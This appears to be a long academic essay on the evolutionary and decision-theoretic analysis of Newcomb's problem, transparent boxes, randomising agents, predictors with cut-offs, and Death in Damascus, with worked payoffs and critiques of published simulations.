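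Evolution favours backtracking, provided that agents are predictable. With perfect prediction and the usual prizes, backtrackers earn $1,000,000 and the others earn $1,000, so under the replicator equation the ratio of backtrackers to others grows by a factor of 1,000 per generation.

Albert and Heiner analyze the causal structure explicitly and conclude that their result does not require the choice to influence the past, or any other unusual causal assumption. An ordinary common cause is enough, because the predictee's type exists before the two players meet and causes both the prediction and the choice. The agents that follow the Disconnection Principle are therefore right that their choice does not affect the box, but they are poorer because their type affects it.

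Agents that follow EDT or FDT, and a two-line script that always takes one box, would all earn as much as a backtracker in this problem, so their shares relative to one another would not change. The model therefore does not show that selection favours backtracking over these other ways of arriving at the same act. Selection can separate them only if they also face situations in which they act differently.

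Suppose that a predictor that is 90% accurate fills the box in half of the rounds, and a lottery fills it with probability one half in the others. The script always takes one box and averages $700,000. A backtracker that can recognise the lottery rounds takes both boxes in those and averages $700,500. This advantage is so small that a population with equal numbers of each at the start takes about 6,400 generations to become 99% backtrackers. If the extra reasoning costs more than $500 per round, the script takes over instead.

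### When the predictor cannot see an agent's type

Albert and Heiner's result depends on the predictor's ability to observe types. In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) studied how this kind of observation affects which types spread in general two-person games. Their agents meet at random and act on their own preferences, which may differ from the payoffs that determine how many copies they leave. The probability that an agent observes its opponent's preferences can be anything from zero to one.

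Dekel and colleagues found that when agents can observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning roughly that the players could not do better as a group. When they cannot, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing only its own act. They also found that in this second case every strict equilibrium, in which any such change would make the player worse off, is stable.

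Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma, so it is the only outcome that can be stable when players cannot see each other's preferences. When they can, mutual defection cannot be stable, because mutual cooperation gives both players a higher payoff.

We can work out how much visibility one-boxers need. Let r be the probability that the predictor recognises an agent's type, and suppose that it then predicts correctly. Otherwise it fills the box with some probability c that is the same for everyone. One-boxers average

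rM + (1 − r)cM

and two-boxers average

(1 − r)cM + K.

The difference is rM − K for any value of c, so one-boxers spread when r is greater than K/M. With the usual prizes, K/M is 0.001, so the predictor needs to recognise only slightly more than one agent in a thousand. If it guesses at random about the others, its overall accuracy is just over 0.5005, the threshold given earlier. If it recognises nobody, both types are equally likely to get the large prize, and two-boxers earn $1,000 more.

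According to Dekel and colleagues, a strict equilibrium may stop being stable even if agents very seldom see a fully revealing signal, a result that Pardo (2017) calls surprising in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*. For example, suppose newcomers to a population of defectors also defect, except that they cooperate when they recognise each other. They lose nothing in the many meetings without a signal and gain in the few with one. But Pardo shows that all strict equilibria remain stable when the signal is almost uninformative, however often it arrives. A player who cooperates because of such a signal will often be facing a defector.

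A one-boxer is less flexible than these newcomers because it gives up K whether or not the predictor has recognised it. It therefore needs r to exceed K/M, while for the newcomers any frequency may be enough.

Agents may also look like a type they do not belong to. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, criticise indirect-evolution models for artificially restricting the strategies that agents may use. Albert and Heiner's model, for instance, has only two types of predictee, and neither can pass for the other. Suppose instead that the predictor relies on a label, and fills the box for 90% of the agents that carry the one-boxers' label. An agent that carries the label and takes both boxes averages $901,000, compared with $900,000 for a one-boxer. If these impostors begin as 1% of the labelled agents, they need about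 4,100 generations to become half of them, assuming that the predictor does not notice. One-boxers can therefore drive out ordinary two-boxers within a few generations but still slowly lose to two-boxers that carry their label.

A forecast of the act itself would catch impostors. In *Rational Cooperation In One-Shot Simultaneous Pd-Situations*, Heiner and Schmidtchen (1995) showed that if two players in a prisoner's dilemma played only once can each forecast the other's actual choice better than chance, equilibria with conditional cooperation may exist alongside mutual defection.

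### A simulated prisoner's dilemma with visible types

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, simulated populations in which agents that follow FDT compete with agents that follow CDT. One of the games was a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs for the agent on the left:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 7 | 1 |
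| Agent defects | 10 | 4 |

The population consisted of 10,000 agents of three types in equal numbers: Cooperators that always cooperate, Defectors that always defect, and FDT agents. The Defectors represented CDT, since a CDT agent defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Before each game, each player received a signal about the other's type. The signal was correct with probability 0.9 and otherwise indicated one of the other two types at random.

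In every generation, the program paired the agents at random 100 times and added up their payoffs. It then copied 1% of the agents and removed 1%, with high earners more likely to be copied and low earners more likely to be removed. To simulate mutation, it also assigned a random type to 0.1% of the agents.

The FDT agents knew the accuracy of the signals and the current share of each type. Topper assumed that any two of them that received the same signal would act the same way. If the opponent's act does not depend on the agent's decision procedure, defecting gains 3, because the agent gets 10 instead of 7 or 4 instead of 1. If the opponent is an FDT agent with the same signal, cooperating gains 3, because their acts match and both get 7 instead of 4. The gains are equal, so an FDT agent cooperates when the probability of facing another FDT agent with the same signal is more than one half.

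In the first generation, an FDT agent that receives the "FDT" signal is 90% likely to be facing another FDT agent, and that opponent is 90% likely to have received the "FDT" signal too. The probability that both are true is therefore 0.81, and the agent cooperates. On any other signal it defects, so it also exploits the Cooperators. Topper calculated average payoffs of 6.8 for FDT agents, 6.1 for Defectors and 3.1 for Cooperators.

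FDT's success depended on the accuracy of the signals. In runs of 2,000 generations, FDT agents always defected at an accuracy of 0.6 or below, and so did no better or worse than Defectors. They became dominant from about 0.65. The rule for cooperating explains this number. Let s be the accuracy of the signal. While the three types are equally common, the probability of a match after an "FDT" signal is s², so FDT agents cooperate only if s is above 0.71. Below that, they defect on every signal. Defectors and FDT agents then earn the same, and the Cooperators, which both types exploit, die out. Once only Defectors and FDT agents remain, in equal numbers, there are fewer false "FDT" signals, and the probability of a match is

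2s²/(1 + s).

This exceeds one half when s is above 0.64, so cooperation can begin after the Cooperators are gone, even though the signal was too weak for it at the start.

Topper also drew the payoffs at random from whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, keeping only sets that formed a prisoner's dilemma. After six runs of 1,000 generations each, Topper concluded that FDT's success generalised very well.

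Topper claims that FDT can never do worse than CDT in this environment. The algebra supports this if only Defectors and FDT agents are present and the payoffs are those in the table, because whenever an FDT agent calculates that it should cooperate, FDT agents also earn more on average than Defectors. But the agents need accurate information about the population. If FDT agents make up 3% of the population but believe they make up 30%, and signals are 90% accurate, they will cooperate when they see the "FDT" signal. They will then average 3.94 while Defectors average 4.01, because most of the agents that send them that signal are Defectors.

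In another test, Defectors began as 90% of the population. FDT still dominated after 1,500 generations, but when Topper set the mutation rate to zero, the ratio stayed at about nine to one. While FDT agents are too rare to cooperate, they act exactly like Defectors, so selection cannot favour either type. Mutation assigns types regardless of payoff, so it makes rare types more common until there are enough FDT agents for cooperation to begin.

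Topper reports that cooperation began when the two types were about equally common, which doesn't fit well with the rest of the set-up. With signals that are 90% accurate, FDT agents facing only Defectors and each other should start to cooperate when they make up about 6.5% of the population. If they made up all of the remaining 10%, they should have cooperated from the start. If Cooperators were half of that 10%, mutation would have been necessary, but cooperation should still have started long before FDT agents reached half the population. A signal accuracy of about 65% would fit the report much better, because FDT agents would then need a 47% share. Topper says only that the parameters were reset for this test. The need for mutation is plausible in any case, but the point at which cooperation begins depends heavily on how accurate the signals are.

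### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Topper's second game was a variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the large box only if it expects that the agent would take just that box if it saw both full. An agent that finds the large box empty takes the small prize.

A CDT agent takes both boxes when it sees them full. An EDT agent would do the same, because it can already see the money, so its choice gives no further evidence about the contents. An FDT agent leaves the small prize behind if the predictor is accurate enough, because the prediction depends on what its decision procedure would output on seeing two full boxes. Behavior that distinguishes FDT from CDT in this game would therefore also distinguish it from EDT, although EDT and FDT recommend the same choice when the box is opaque.

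Let H be the high prize and L the low one. An agent that would leave the low prize behind averages pH + (1 − p)L, because it still gets L when the predictor is wrong. An agent that always takes everything averages (1 − p)H + L. The agent that leaves the low prize does better when

L/H < 2 − 1/p.

Topper began with 3,000 agents, half following each theory, and set H to 10,000, L to 1,000 and p to 0.99. FDT agents then average 9,910 per round and CDT agents 1,100. With these prizes, FDT agents earn more at any accuracy above about 0.53. FDT spread so quickly that even a population that started with only CDT agents reached the same state as the mixed one within 200 generations, after mutation had introduced FDT.

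The number of generations this takes depends largely on the program's rule for replacing agents, which copied only 1% of the agents in each generation. If every agent instead left copies in proportion to its payoff, as in the replicator equation, FDT agents would go from half of the population to more than 99% in three generations.

Topper then ran the program six more times with a random accuracy between 0.5 and 1 and random prizes between 1 and 1,000,000, with the high prize always larger than the low one. After 500 generations, FDT had taken over in three runs, and CDT had not defeated it in the other three. When the inequality above does not hold, FDT agents take both boxes too, so the two types have the same expected payoff and any difference between them is due to chance.

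The three takeovers are close to what the inequality predicts. If the ratio L/H is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the accuracy anywhere between 0.5 and 1, then the inequality holds with probability

2 − 2 ln 2 ≈ 0.61.

That averages between three and four runs out of six. A thousand more runs would improve the estimate of 0.61, but a page of algebra gives the exact value.

### What the programmer decides in advance

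The programmer decides beforehand what each type does and how often the predictor is right. Those decisions and the prizes fix the average payoffs, and the program then copies the agents that earn more. The simulation of the transparent boxes therefore confirms the payoff inequality and shows how fast the higher earners spread under a particular rule of replacement. At an accuracy of 0.99, it could not have favoured two-boxing without a programming error or a very unlikely run of chance events. Causal decision theorists already accept the inequality, so confirming it does not settle whether it is sensible to leave the visible $1,000 behind, which is one of the philosophical questions Topper hoped the simulations would settle empirically.

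A programmer could make two-boxing spread by writing a predictor that cannot tell one-boxers from two-boxers, because two-boxers would then earn $1,000 more.

How a programmer codes a decision theory can also decide the result. In Topper's third game, every agent guesses a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two thirds of the average is best. The population began with equal numbers of random guessers, FDT agents and CDT agents. The CDT agents knew how common each type was, but Topper had them leave other CDT agents out when they estimated the average. In the first round, they guessed 23.68 as a result, while FDT agents guessed 21.05, which was exactly right. FDT eventually settled at about 78% of the population and CDT at 22%.

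CDT doesn't require this omission. A CDT agent treats the guesses of others as unaffected by its own, but it can still predict them correctly. If the CDT agents had estimated everyone's guesses correctly, they and the FDT agents would all have guessed 20, the average would have been 30, and neither type would have had an advantage. Topper concedes that the CDT agents' behaviour in this game is "perhaps rather shallow" and calls the method an approximation.

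The prisoner's dilemma simulation is more informative because the behaviour of its FDT agents changes with the population. Its assumptions imply that a signal accuracy of 0.65 can be enough even though 0.71 is necessary at the start, and that FDT may need mutation before it can spread. Most people would not see either result without running the program or doing the algebra.

A simulation could reveal more about Newcomb's problem if the predictor's accuracy were not fixed. Predictors could earn money for correct predictions, pay to inspect agents, and be subject to selection themselves. While both types of agent are common, a predictor that inspects is more accurate and may earn back the cost. But once 99% of the agents take one box, a predictor that fills every box without inspecting is right 99% of the time and avoids that cost. If such predictors take over, two-boxers earn $1,001,000 to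 the one-boxers' $1,000,000 and become more common again, although they need about 2,400 generations to grow from 1% of the population to 10%. At some point inspection becomes worth its cost again. The two populations might settle at a steady mixture or keep cycling, depending on the cost of inspection and how quickly each population changes.

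## When the predictor rewards one-boxing: how it treats random choice

A coin-flipper ranks between one-boxers and two-boxers when the predictor is equally accurate about both acts. Other predictors respond differently to random choice, and some of them make a randomising agent the richest in the population. To see when, suppose that agents differ only in q, the probability of taking one box, and that each copy inherits its parent's q. The average payoff is still

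V(q) = f(q)M + (1 − q)K.

The second term does not depend on the predictor. With the usual prizes, it grows by $10 each time q falls by one percentage point. Everything else depends on the shape of f, the probability that the predictor fills the box.

Compared with an agent that always takes one box, a randomising agent gains (1 − q)K from small prizes and loses [f(1) − f(q)]M from large ones. It therefore earns more when

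f(1) − f(q) < (1 − q)K/M.

So an agent that takes both boxes 1% of the time earns more on average only if this lowers its chance of a full box by less than 0.001 percentage points. This condition is strict, but some predictors meet it easily. The table gives the average payoffs under four rules for filling the box.

| The predictor fills the box | q = 0 | q = 1/2 | q = 3/4 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
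| with probability q | $1,000 | $500,500 | $750,250 | $1,000,000 |
| if at least two of three simulations take one box | $1,000 | $500,500 | $844,000 | $1,000,000 |
| if q is above 1/2 | $1,000 | $500 | $1,000,250 | $1,000,000 |
| only for agents that take one box without randomising | $1,000 | $500 | $250 | $1,000,000 |

Agents that never randomise earn the same under all four rules.

### Filling the box in proportion to q

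Under a rule that Neal attributes to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, a predictor who expects an agent to take one box with probability q fills the opaque box with probability q. A predictor that runs the agent once, with fresh random numbers, also fills the box with probability q. The rule preserves the original dispute, since evidential decision theory recommends q = 1 and causal decision theory recommends q = 0.

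Here f is a straight line. For any straight line f(q) = a + bq, the payoff is

V(q) = aM + K + q(bM − K),

which is also a straight line. It rises with q if b is greater than K/M, falls if b is smaller, and is flat if the two are equal. One of the fixed choices is therefore always at least as good as any random one. The same is true if the graph of f bends upwards, because a randomising agent then gets a full box even less often than on the straight line.

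When f(q) = q, selection pushes q towards 1. If the agents' values of q are initially spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average starts at 1/2 and, under the replicator equation, rises to about 2/3 after one generation, 0.92 after ten and 0.99 after 98. If b were below K/M, selection would push q towards 0 instead.

### A majority of three simulations

A predictor whose simulations are unreliable may run several and go by the majority result. Neal analyses the case of three simulations. He considers only agents that randomise deliberately, with each simulation making its own independent draw. He sets aside differences between simulations that have other causes, such as one simulated participant being distracted.

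All three simulations take one box with probability q³, and exactly two do so with probability 3q²(1 − q). The predictor therefore fills the box with probability

f(q) = 3q² − 2q³.

If the predictor runs one simulation, an agent that takes both boxes 1% of the time has a 1% chance of getting an empty box. If it runs three, the box is empty only when the agent takes both boxes in at least two of them, which happens about 0.03% of the time. Occasional two-boxing therefore costs the agent very little money.

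The slope of the payoff is 6q(1 − q)M − K, and the best policy is where the slope falls to zero:

q = 1/2 + 1/2 × √(1 − 2K/(3M)).

With the usual prizes, Neal obtains q = 0.999833306, which means taking both boxes about once in 6,000 rounds. The predictor fills this agent's box with probability 0.999999917. The agent averages $1,000,000.08 per round, a little over 8 cents more than it would get by always taking one box, because it collects about 17 cents in small prizes and loses about 8 cents through empty boxes. Neal concedes that this gain is underwhelming, but it is enough to prove that randomising can be the best policy.

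The gain grows with the small prize. If K is $300,000, the best q is about 0.947 and the average payoff is about $1,007,771, so randomising adds $7,771 per round.

Selection favours the mixed policy in both cases, but at very different speeds. If K is $300,000 and agents with the best q start as 1% of a population of one-boxers, they become half of it in about 594 generations. With the usual prizes, their advantage is only eight cents in a million dollars, so they need about 55 million generations. In any real population, luck or a tiny difference in running costs would matter more than that advantage.

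A population of two-boxers may never reach q = 0.947. When K is $300,000, an agent that takes one box 5% of the time gives up $15,000 in small prizes on average and gains only $7,250 from the opaque box, which is full less than 1% of the time. It therefore earns less than a two-boxer. A mutant does better than two-boxers only if its q is above about 0.108. If mutations change q in small steps, selection removes each mutant and the population stays at q = 0. If they sometimes change q by 0.2 or more, a mutant can pass this threshold, and later mutations can then raise q to 0.947. With the usual prizes, the threshold is only 0.0003 and hardly matters.

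Neal also asks whether an agent that thinks about the problem would choose this policy for itself. On the same assumptions as in his case of a single simulation, the agent has a 1/4 chance of being real. If it is, taking one box costs K. If it is one of the three simulations, its choice matters only when the other two disagree, which has probability 2q(1 − q), and taking one box then gains M. The expected advantage of taking one box is

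−K/4 + (3/4) × 2q(1 − q)M.

This is zero at the same value of q, 0.999833306, so the agent will not regret its draw, whatever the result. The policy is also stable, because taking both boxes would look better at a slightly higher q and taking one box would look better at a slightly lower q. CDT and EDT agree here because Neal assumes that the agent's copies share its q but that the result of its draw is no evidence about theirs.

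Neal takes this to refute the idea that the real and simulated participants are one person who must always make the same choice. The formula is also negative when q is exactly 0 or 1, because a single vote cannot change a unanimous result. An agent that is certain its copies will all make the same choice, whether one box or both, would therefore prefer to take both. If it is certain they will take both, a reasoning agent can get stuck at two-boxing, just as a population can.

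Game theorists would say the agent in this example has imperfect recall, because it cannot tell which of several identical decisions it is facing. According to *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), a single agent with perfect recall never does better by randomising, but an agent with imperfect recall may have to randomise to do its best. An AI system that its makers first test in simulation can be in this position, since the deployed system generally lacks the information the simulated one had. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes a strong equivalence between such problems and maximising a polynomial, which in Neal's example is the cubic V(q).

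### More simulations, and a cut-off at one half

With more simulations, the majority more reliably shows whether q is above or below one half, so an agent can take both boxes more often without losing the large prize. The table shows the best policy with the usual prizes when the predictor follows the majority.

| Number of simulations | Best q | Gain over always taking one box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0 |
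| 3 | 0.9998 | $0.08 |
| 11 | 0.946 | $45 |
| 101 | 0.703 | $287 |

A predictor that could run the agent repeatedly, or read q from its code, would fill the box whenever q is above one half. *Cheating Omega*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, exploits this rule. The agent tosses two quantum coins and takes both boxes only if both land tails. It takes one box with probability 3/4, so the predictor always fills the box and the agent averages $1,000,250. The agent would average almost $1,000,500 with a single coin biased slightly toward one-boxing, but only $500 with a fair coin if the predictor requires q to be strictly above one half.

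The method also works against a predictor that makes mistakes. If the predictor reverses its forecast 1% of the time, the two-coin agent averages $990,250, compared with $990,000 for a one-boxer and $11,000 for a two-boxer. The advantage over one-boxers is still $250 because every agent with q above one half has the same chance of a full box.

*Cheating Omega* contains a slip about the least accurate predictors. It gives two-boxers an average of $500,500 when the predictor merely tosses a coin, but they collect the small prize every time and so average $501,000. This is more than any randomising agent earns. If p is the probability that the predictor does not reverse its forecast, a coin biased just past one half beats both fixed choices when

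pM + K/2 > (1 − p)M + K,

or p > 0.50025.

Under an exact cut-off, selection pushes q down towards one half. If two-coin agents begin as 1% of a population of one-boxers, they become half of it in about 18,400 generations, and agents with a lower q then slowly displace them. There is no best q, because a value above one half but closer to it always pays slightly more. At exactly one half, the payoff drops to $500.

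The population will stay some distance from one half, and that distance depends on the size and frequency of errors in copying q. An agent with q = 0.51 earns $10 more than one with q = 0.52, a difference of 0.001%. This advantage disappears if copying errors push just one more descendant in 100,000 across one half from 0.51 than from 0.52.

A reasoning agent may be unable to follow a policy that pays this well. Suppose it has settled on the two-coin policy and knows the predictor's rule, so it knows that the box is full. The coins then land on the result for one-boxing. CDT and EDT still recommend two-boxing, as they do when the boxes are transparent. But if the agent always two-boxes, its real q is 0, and a predictor that reads its code will leave the box empty. The agent then earns $1,000, while a script that follows the coins averages $1,000,250.

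Neal thinks unpredictable randomisation violates his condition on what an agent may privately know, because the agent can deduce what is in the box. An agent that knows its own q can be certain that the prediction is right if it draws one box and wrong if it draws two. Neal suggests a weaker condition, under which private knowledge must not change the agent's confidence in the prediction before it knows the result of the draw. Several commenters on *Cheating Omega* similarly objected that a predictor that dice can fool is not the predictor in the original problem.

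### Where a cut-off might come from

A cut-off may look like an arbitrary weakness in the predictor, but it can arise when the predictor has its own money at stake. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, describe an investor, Alice, who can lend $100,000 to a robot that acts for Bob. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000. If it defects, it steals the $100,000. For $2,000, Alice can examine the robot and learn the probability, c, that it will cooperate. Having paid, she does best to lend whenever

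20,000c > 100,000(1 − c),

that is, whenever c is above 5/6, or about 83.3%.

A robot that cooperates 83.5% of the time is therefore good enough for Alice and earns Bob an average of $33,200, compared with $20,000 from a robot that always cooperates. If Alice examined every robot and Bob copied robots in proportion to their earnings, the 83.5% robots would grow from 1% of the population to more than half within ten generations. This growth is much faster than in Newcomb's problem because the stolen money is large compared with the gain from cooperating.

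However, Alice earns only about $200 on average from an 83.5% robot, which does not cover the cost of examining it. So she will stop examining robots, and Bob will then do better with a robot that always defects. Kovařík and colleagues show that the only equilibrium is for Alice to refuse to lend, as she would if she could not examine robots.

Kovařík and colleagues also consider a game in which Alice can make a safer, less profitable loan and the robot cannot tell which kind it has received. If c falls below about 88%, Alice prefers the safer loan, which is worse for Bob. In one equilibrium of this game, Bob usually sends a robot that cooperates about 88% of the time and occasionally sends one that always defects, while Alice sometimes examines the robot and sometimes makes the safer loan without examining it. Both profit if examination is cheap enough. A predictor with more than two possible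 responses can thus keep q higher than one that can only fill the box or leave it empty.

### Empty boxes for agents that randomise

Nozick closed this loophole in an endnote to his 1969 paper, where he specified that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to randomise deliberately, for example by flipping a coin. A randomising agent then averages (1 − q)K. The coin-flipper averages $500, half as much as a two-boxer, and does worst of the three types in the earlier simple model. An agent that takes one box 99% of the time averages $10.

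Neal considers this restriction unmotivated. He compares it to a rule that the predictor will leave the box empty if the participant uses logarithms while deliberating. Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Newcomb's Problem* attributes the restriction to Newcomb himself and objects that it violates "algorithm-independence", roughly the principle that payoffs should depend on what agents choose, not how they choose it.

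Even an unfair restriction can affect which agents survive. A client might well refuse to open a large account for a trading agent whose honesty depends on a coin toss. One-boxers would then earn 1,000 times as much as two-boxers and spread through any population that contained them. But if every agent began as a two-boxer, gradual change could never produce a population of one-boxers. A mutation would have to jump straight to q = 1, because agents with any q strictly between 0 and 1 earn less than the two-boxers' $1,000.

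An agent that means to take one box may still have a tiny chance of doing something else, so one commenter on *Cheating Omega* suggested filling the box for agents whose q is above 99.95%, instead of requiring certainty. With a cut-off of t, the most an agent can gain by randomising is just under (1 − t)K, which is $500 for a cut-off of one half but only 50 cents for a cut-off of 99.95%. Selection would still push q down towards the cut-off, but the agents would almost always take one box.

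### Random numbers that the predictor can reproduce

Arbital's entry offers another way to deal with agents that flip a coin, which is to suppose that the predictor can foresee how the coin will land and so predict the act itself. Kovařík and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. An opponent gains nothing by learning these probabilities, but wins every time if it learns which move the robot is about to make.

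A predictor that foresees the draw in Newcomb's problem gives the agent M whenever it is about to take one box and only K whenever it is about to take both. The payoff is

V(q) = qM + (1 − q)K,

the same straight line as when the predictor fills the box with probability q. The two-coin agent now averages $750,250 instead of $1,000,250. Similarly, if Alice could foresee each act of the 83.5% robot, she would refuse to lend whenever it was about to steal, and Bob's average would fall from $33,200 to $16,700.

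The source of the random numbers therefore matters. *Cheating Omega* acknowledges that an advanced predictor can reproduce pseudorandom numbers, so the agent needs suitable hardware, such as a quantum random number generator. People can also choose in ways that seem random to them but are predictable. In one of Neal's examples, a participant takes one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. She may not know the result until she adds them up, but anyone who can simulate her thoughts, or perhaps just knows her number and her plan, can work it out first.

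We can calculate how often a predictor must foresee the draw to make randomising unprofitable. Suppose it foresees the draw with probability r and otherwise fills the box whenever q is above one half. For an agent with q above one half,

V(q) = M + (1 − q)(K − rM).

Randomising beats always taking one box only if r is below K/M, which is 0.001. If r is 0.0005, selection still pushes q down towards one half, but an agent can gain at most $250 by randomising, instead of $500. If r is 0.01, the two-coin agent earns $2,250 less than a one-boxer, and selection pushes q up to 1.

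An agent may not be able to tell whether its random numbers are secret. *Cheating Omega* describes an AI whose makers confine it to a simulated world and give it what appears to be a quantum random number generator. The numbers actually come from a list that the makers prepared in advance. A predictor with access to the list would know every draw, so an AI that followed the two-coin policy would expect to average $1,000,250 but would actually average $750,250.

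## When the predictor works against the agent

In Newcomb's problem, a one-boxer benefits from being predictable, because the predictor fills the opaque box when it expects one-boxing. Other predictors gain whatever the agent loses, like a goalkeeper who guesses which way a penalty will go. Against such a predictor, an agent that chooses at random can earn more than any agent that always makes the same choice.

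### Matching pennies with a predictor

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose a predictor with accuracy p tries to match the agent's choice, and the agent gets 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A predictable agent wins with probability 1 − p. An agent that tosses a fair coin wins with probability 1/2 against any predictor that cannot foresee the toss.

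At an accuracy of 0.9, predictable agents average a payoff of 0.1 and coin-flippers average 0.5. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of coin-flippers to predictable agents grows fivefold in each generation. Coin-flippers that start as 1% of the population rise to 5%, 20%, 56%, 86% and 97% over the first five generations, and pass 99% in the sixth. At any accuracy above one half, the coin-flipper beats both the agent that always chooses heads and the agent that always chooses tails. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, if the predictor is equally accurate about both acts, the coin-flipper's average payoff falls between those of the agent that always takes one box and the agent that always takes both.

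A biased coin is less useful. If q is now the probability of heads, a predictor that reads q names the likelier side, and the agent wins with probability

V(q) = min(q, 1 − q).

An agent with q = 0.6 wins 40% of the time, and one with q = 0.51 wins 49%. Selection pushes q towards one half from both sides, and small errors in copying q barely lower an agent's win rate. By contrast, Newcomb's problem has an exact cut-off, so an agent whose q slips to one half loses the million.

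The coin also tolerates a much better-informed rival. Suppose the predictor foresees the toss with probability r and otherwise guesses. The coin-flipper then wins with probability (1 − r)/2, which is more than 1 − p as long as

r < 2p − 1.

When p is 0.9, randomising is worthwhile if the predictor foresees fewer than 80% of the tosses. In Newcomb's problem with a cut-off at one half, it stops being worthwhile once the predictor foresees one draw in a thousand.

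A population can be hard to predict even if none of its members flips a coin. If half of the agents always choose heads and the other half always choose tails, a predictor that cannot tell them apart is right only half the time. Coin-flippers have an advantage over these agents only when the predictor can recognise individuals, or when one choice becomes more common and the predictor detects this.

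### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, turned an old story about a similar contest into a decision problem called *Death in Damascus*. In the story, a man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that the appointment had always been in Aleppo. In the decision problem, the man knows that Death works from an appointment book written weeks ago from highly reliable predictions. He dies if and only if the book names the city where he will be.

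Let survival be worth 10 and death 0, and let d be the man's probability that Death will be in Damascus. According to CDT, staying is worth 10(1 − d) and fleeing is worth 10d. The best act therefore depends on d, unlike in Newcomb's problem, where CDT recommends two-boxing whatever the agent believes about the box. And d depends on what the man expects to do. If he is sure he will stay, he should think Death will be in Damascus, which makes fleeing better. If he is sure he will flee, staying is better.

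Therefore, neither fixed choice is ratifiable. A policy is ratifiable if each of its acts is best given the predictions and responses that the policy brings about.

Causal decision theorists have tried to solve this by modelling deliberation as a gradual process. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) give an example in which the agent values its life at $1,000, fleeing costs $1 and Death is never wrong. If the agent starts 90% confident that it will stay, staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899. It therefore becomes more confident that it will flee, which makes fleeing less attractive, and it recalculates. The process ends when the two options are worth the same, with the agent 50.05% confident that it will stay.

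The agent still has to choose a city, and defenders of CDT disagree about how it should. In James Joyce's view, it may then choose either city or toss a coin of any bias, whereas Frank Arntzenius thinks CDT determines only what the agent should believe. Soares and Levinstein assume that it tosses a mental coin whose odds match its beliefs. Death can predict the coin but the agent can't, so the agent dies in whichever city it chooses, and almost half the time it has also paid $1 to leave Damascus. An FDT agent treats Death's location as depending on its own decision procedure, so it expects to die in either city and stays in Damascus to save the dollar.

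An agent that follows CDT can lose more if someone offers it a side bet. *death in damascus*, an article on LessWrong, describes a ticket that costs $1 and pays $11 if the agent survives. The agent thinks it has a 50% chance or better of surviving in at least one of the two cities, so the ticket seems worth at least $5.50. If it buys the ticket without reconsidering its beliefs, it will realise after choosing a city that Death is probably there too. The seller can then buy the ticket back for a cent.

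### A coin that Death cannot predict

Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) adds a merchant who, for a small fee, will toss a coin to decide where the agent goes. Death can foresee whether the agent will accept, but not how the coin will land. An agent that accepts has an even chance of survival, while one that chooses for itself almost certainly dies.

CDT never ranks the coin first, even if the fee is only one cent. Whatever the agent believes about Death's location, the coin is worth 5 minus the fee. The values of staying and fleeing, 10(1 − d) and 10d, always add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. Ahmed argues that accepting the offer is the only rational choice and concludes that CDT is false.

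Selection would favour agents that use the coin. If Death is right 90% of the time, half of them survive each meeting, compared with a tenth of the agents that choose for themselves. This is the same fivefold ratio as in matching pennies. On average, agents that use the coin earn 5 before the fee and the others earn 1, so the coin is worth using at any fee below 4, which is 40% of the value of a life.

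As Spencer observes in *An argument against causal decision theory*, most defenders of CDT remain unconvinced by such counterexamples. One of their replies is that the agent could toss a coin of its own without paying anyone. Ahmed's case has to exclude this by assuming that Death can foresee any method of choosing except the merchant's coin. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz examines that assumption in a blog post that is also called *Dicing with death*. If an agent finishes deliberating and is still undecided, something has to break the tie. Schwarz compares the payoffs of CDT and EDT according to what Death can foresee:

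| Death can foresee | Average for CDT | Average for EDT |
|---|---|---|
| neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 minus the fee |
| only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| only the tie-break | 0 | 5 minus the fee |
| both | 0 | 0 |

CDT does better in the first two cases because its agent stays undecided and so makes an unpredictable choice without paying. Only the third case, which is Ahmed's, favours EDT. This case is easy to produce with software. A program may break ties with pseudorandom numbers, which a predictor can reproduce, while the merchant sells access to a physical source of randomness. If the program has its own physical source, it is in one of the first two cases and does not need the merchant.

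Schwarz also doubts that CDT recommends indecision in the third case. An undecided agent knows that Death will foresee the tie-break, so going to either city or using the coin looks better than remaining undecided. But if the agent is sure it will use the coin, going straight to Aleppo looks better still, because it offers the same chance of survival without the fee. CDT therefore endorses no choice, which Schwarz finds "a little awkward" but not absurd. If the fee were the loss of both arms, he argues, an agent confident that it would use the coin might well wonder why it should not go to Aleppo and keep its arms.

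Schwarz's reasoning holds for an agent that changes its mind after Death has made the prediction. But selection acts on types, and Death would foresee that a type inclined to change its mind in this way will go to Aleppo. Agents of this type would save the fee but usually die. The type could spread only if Death could not distinguish it from agents that use the coin.

Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, asks how Death could foresee the agent's choice. Statistics about the agent's past are of little use, because the agent has never been in such a situation. Simulating its reasoning does not help either, because the reasoning ends in a tie between the two cities. If the agent itself cannot know which city it will choose, Lu sees no good reason to believe that Death can. This objection is serious when the agent is human, but it does not apply to a program that breaks ties with pseudorandom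 numbers.

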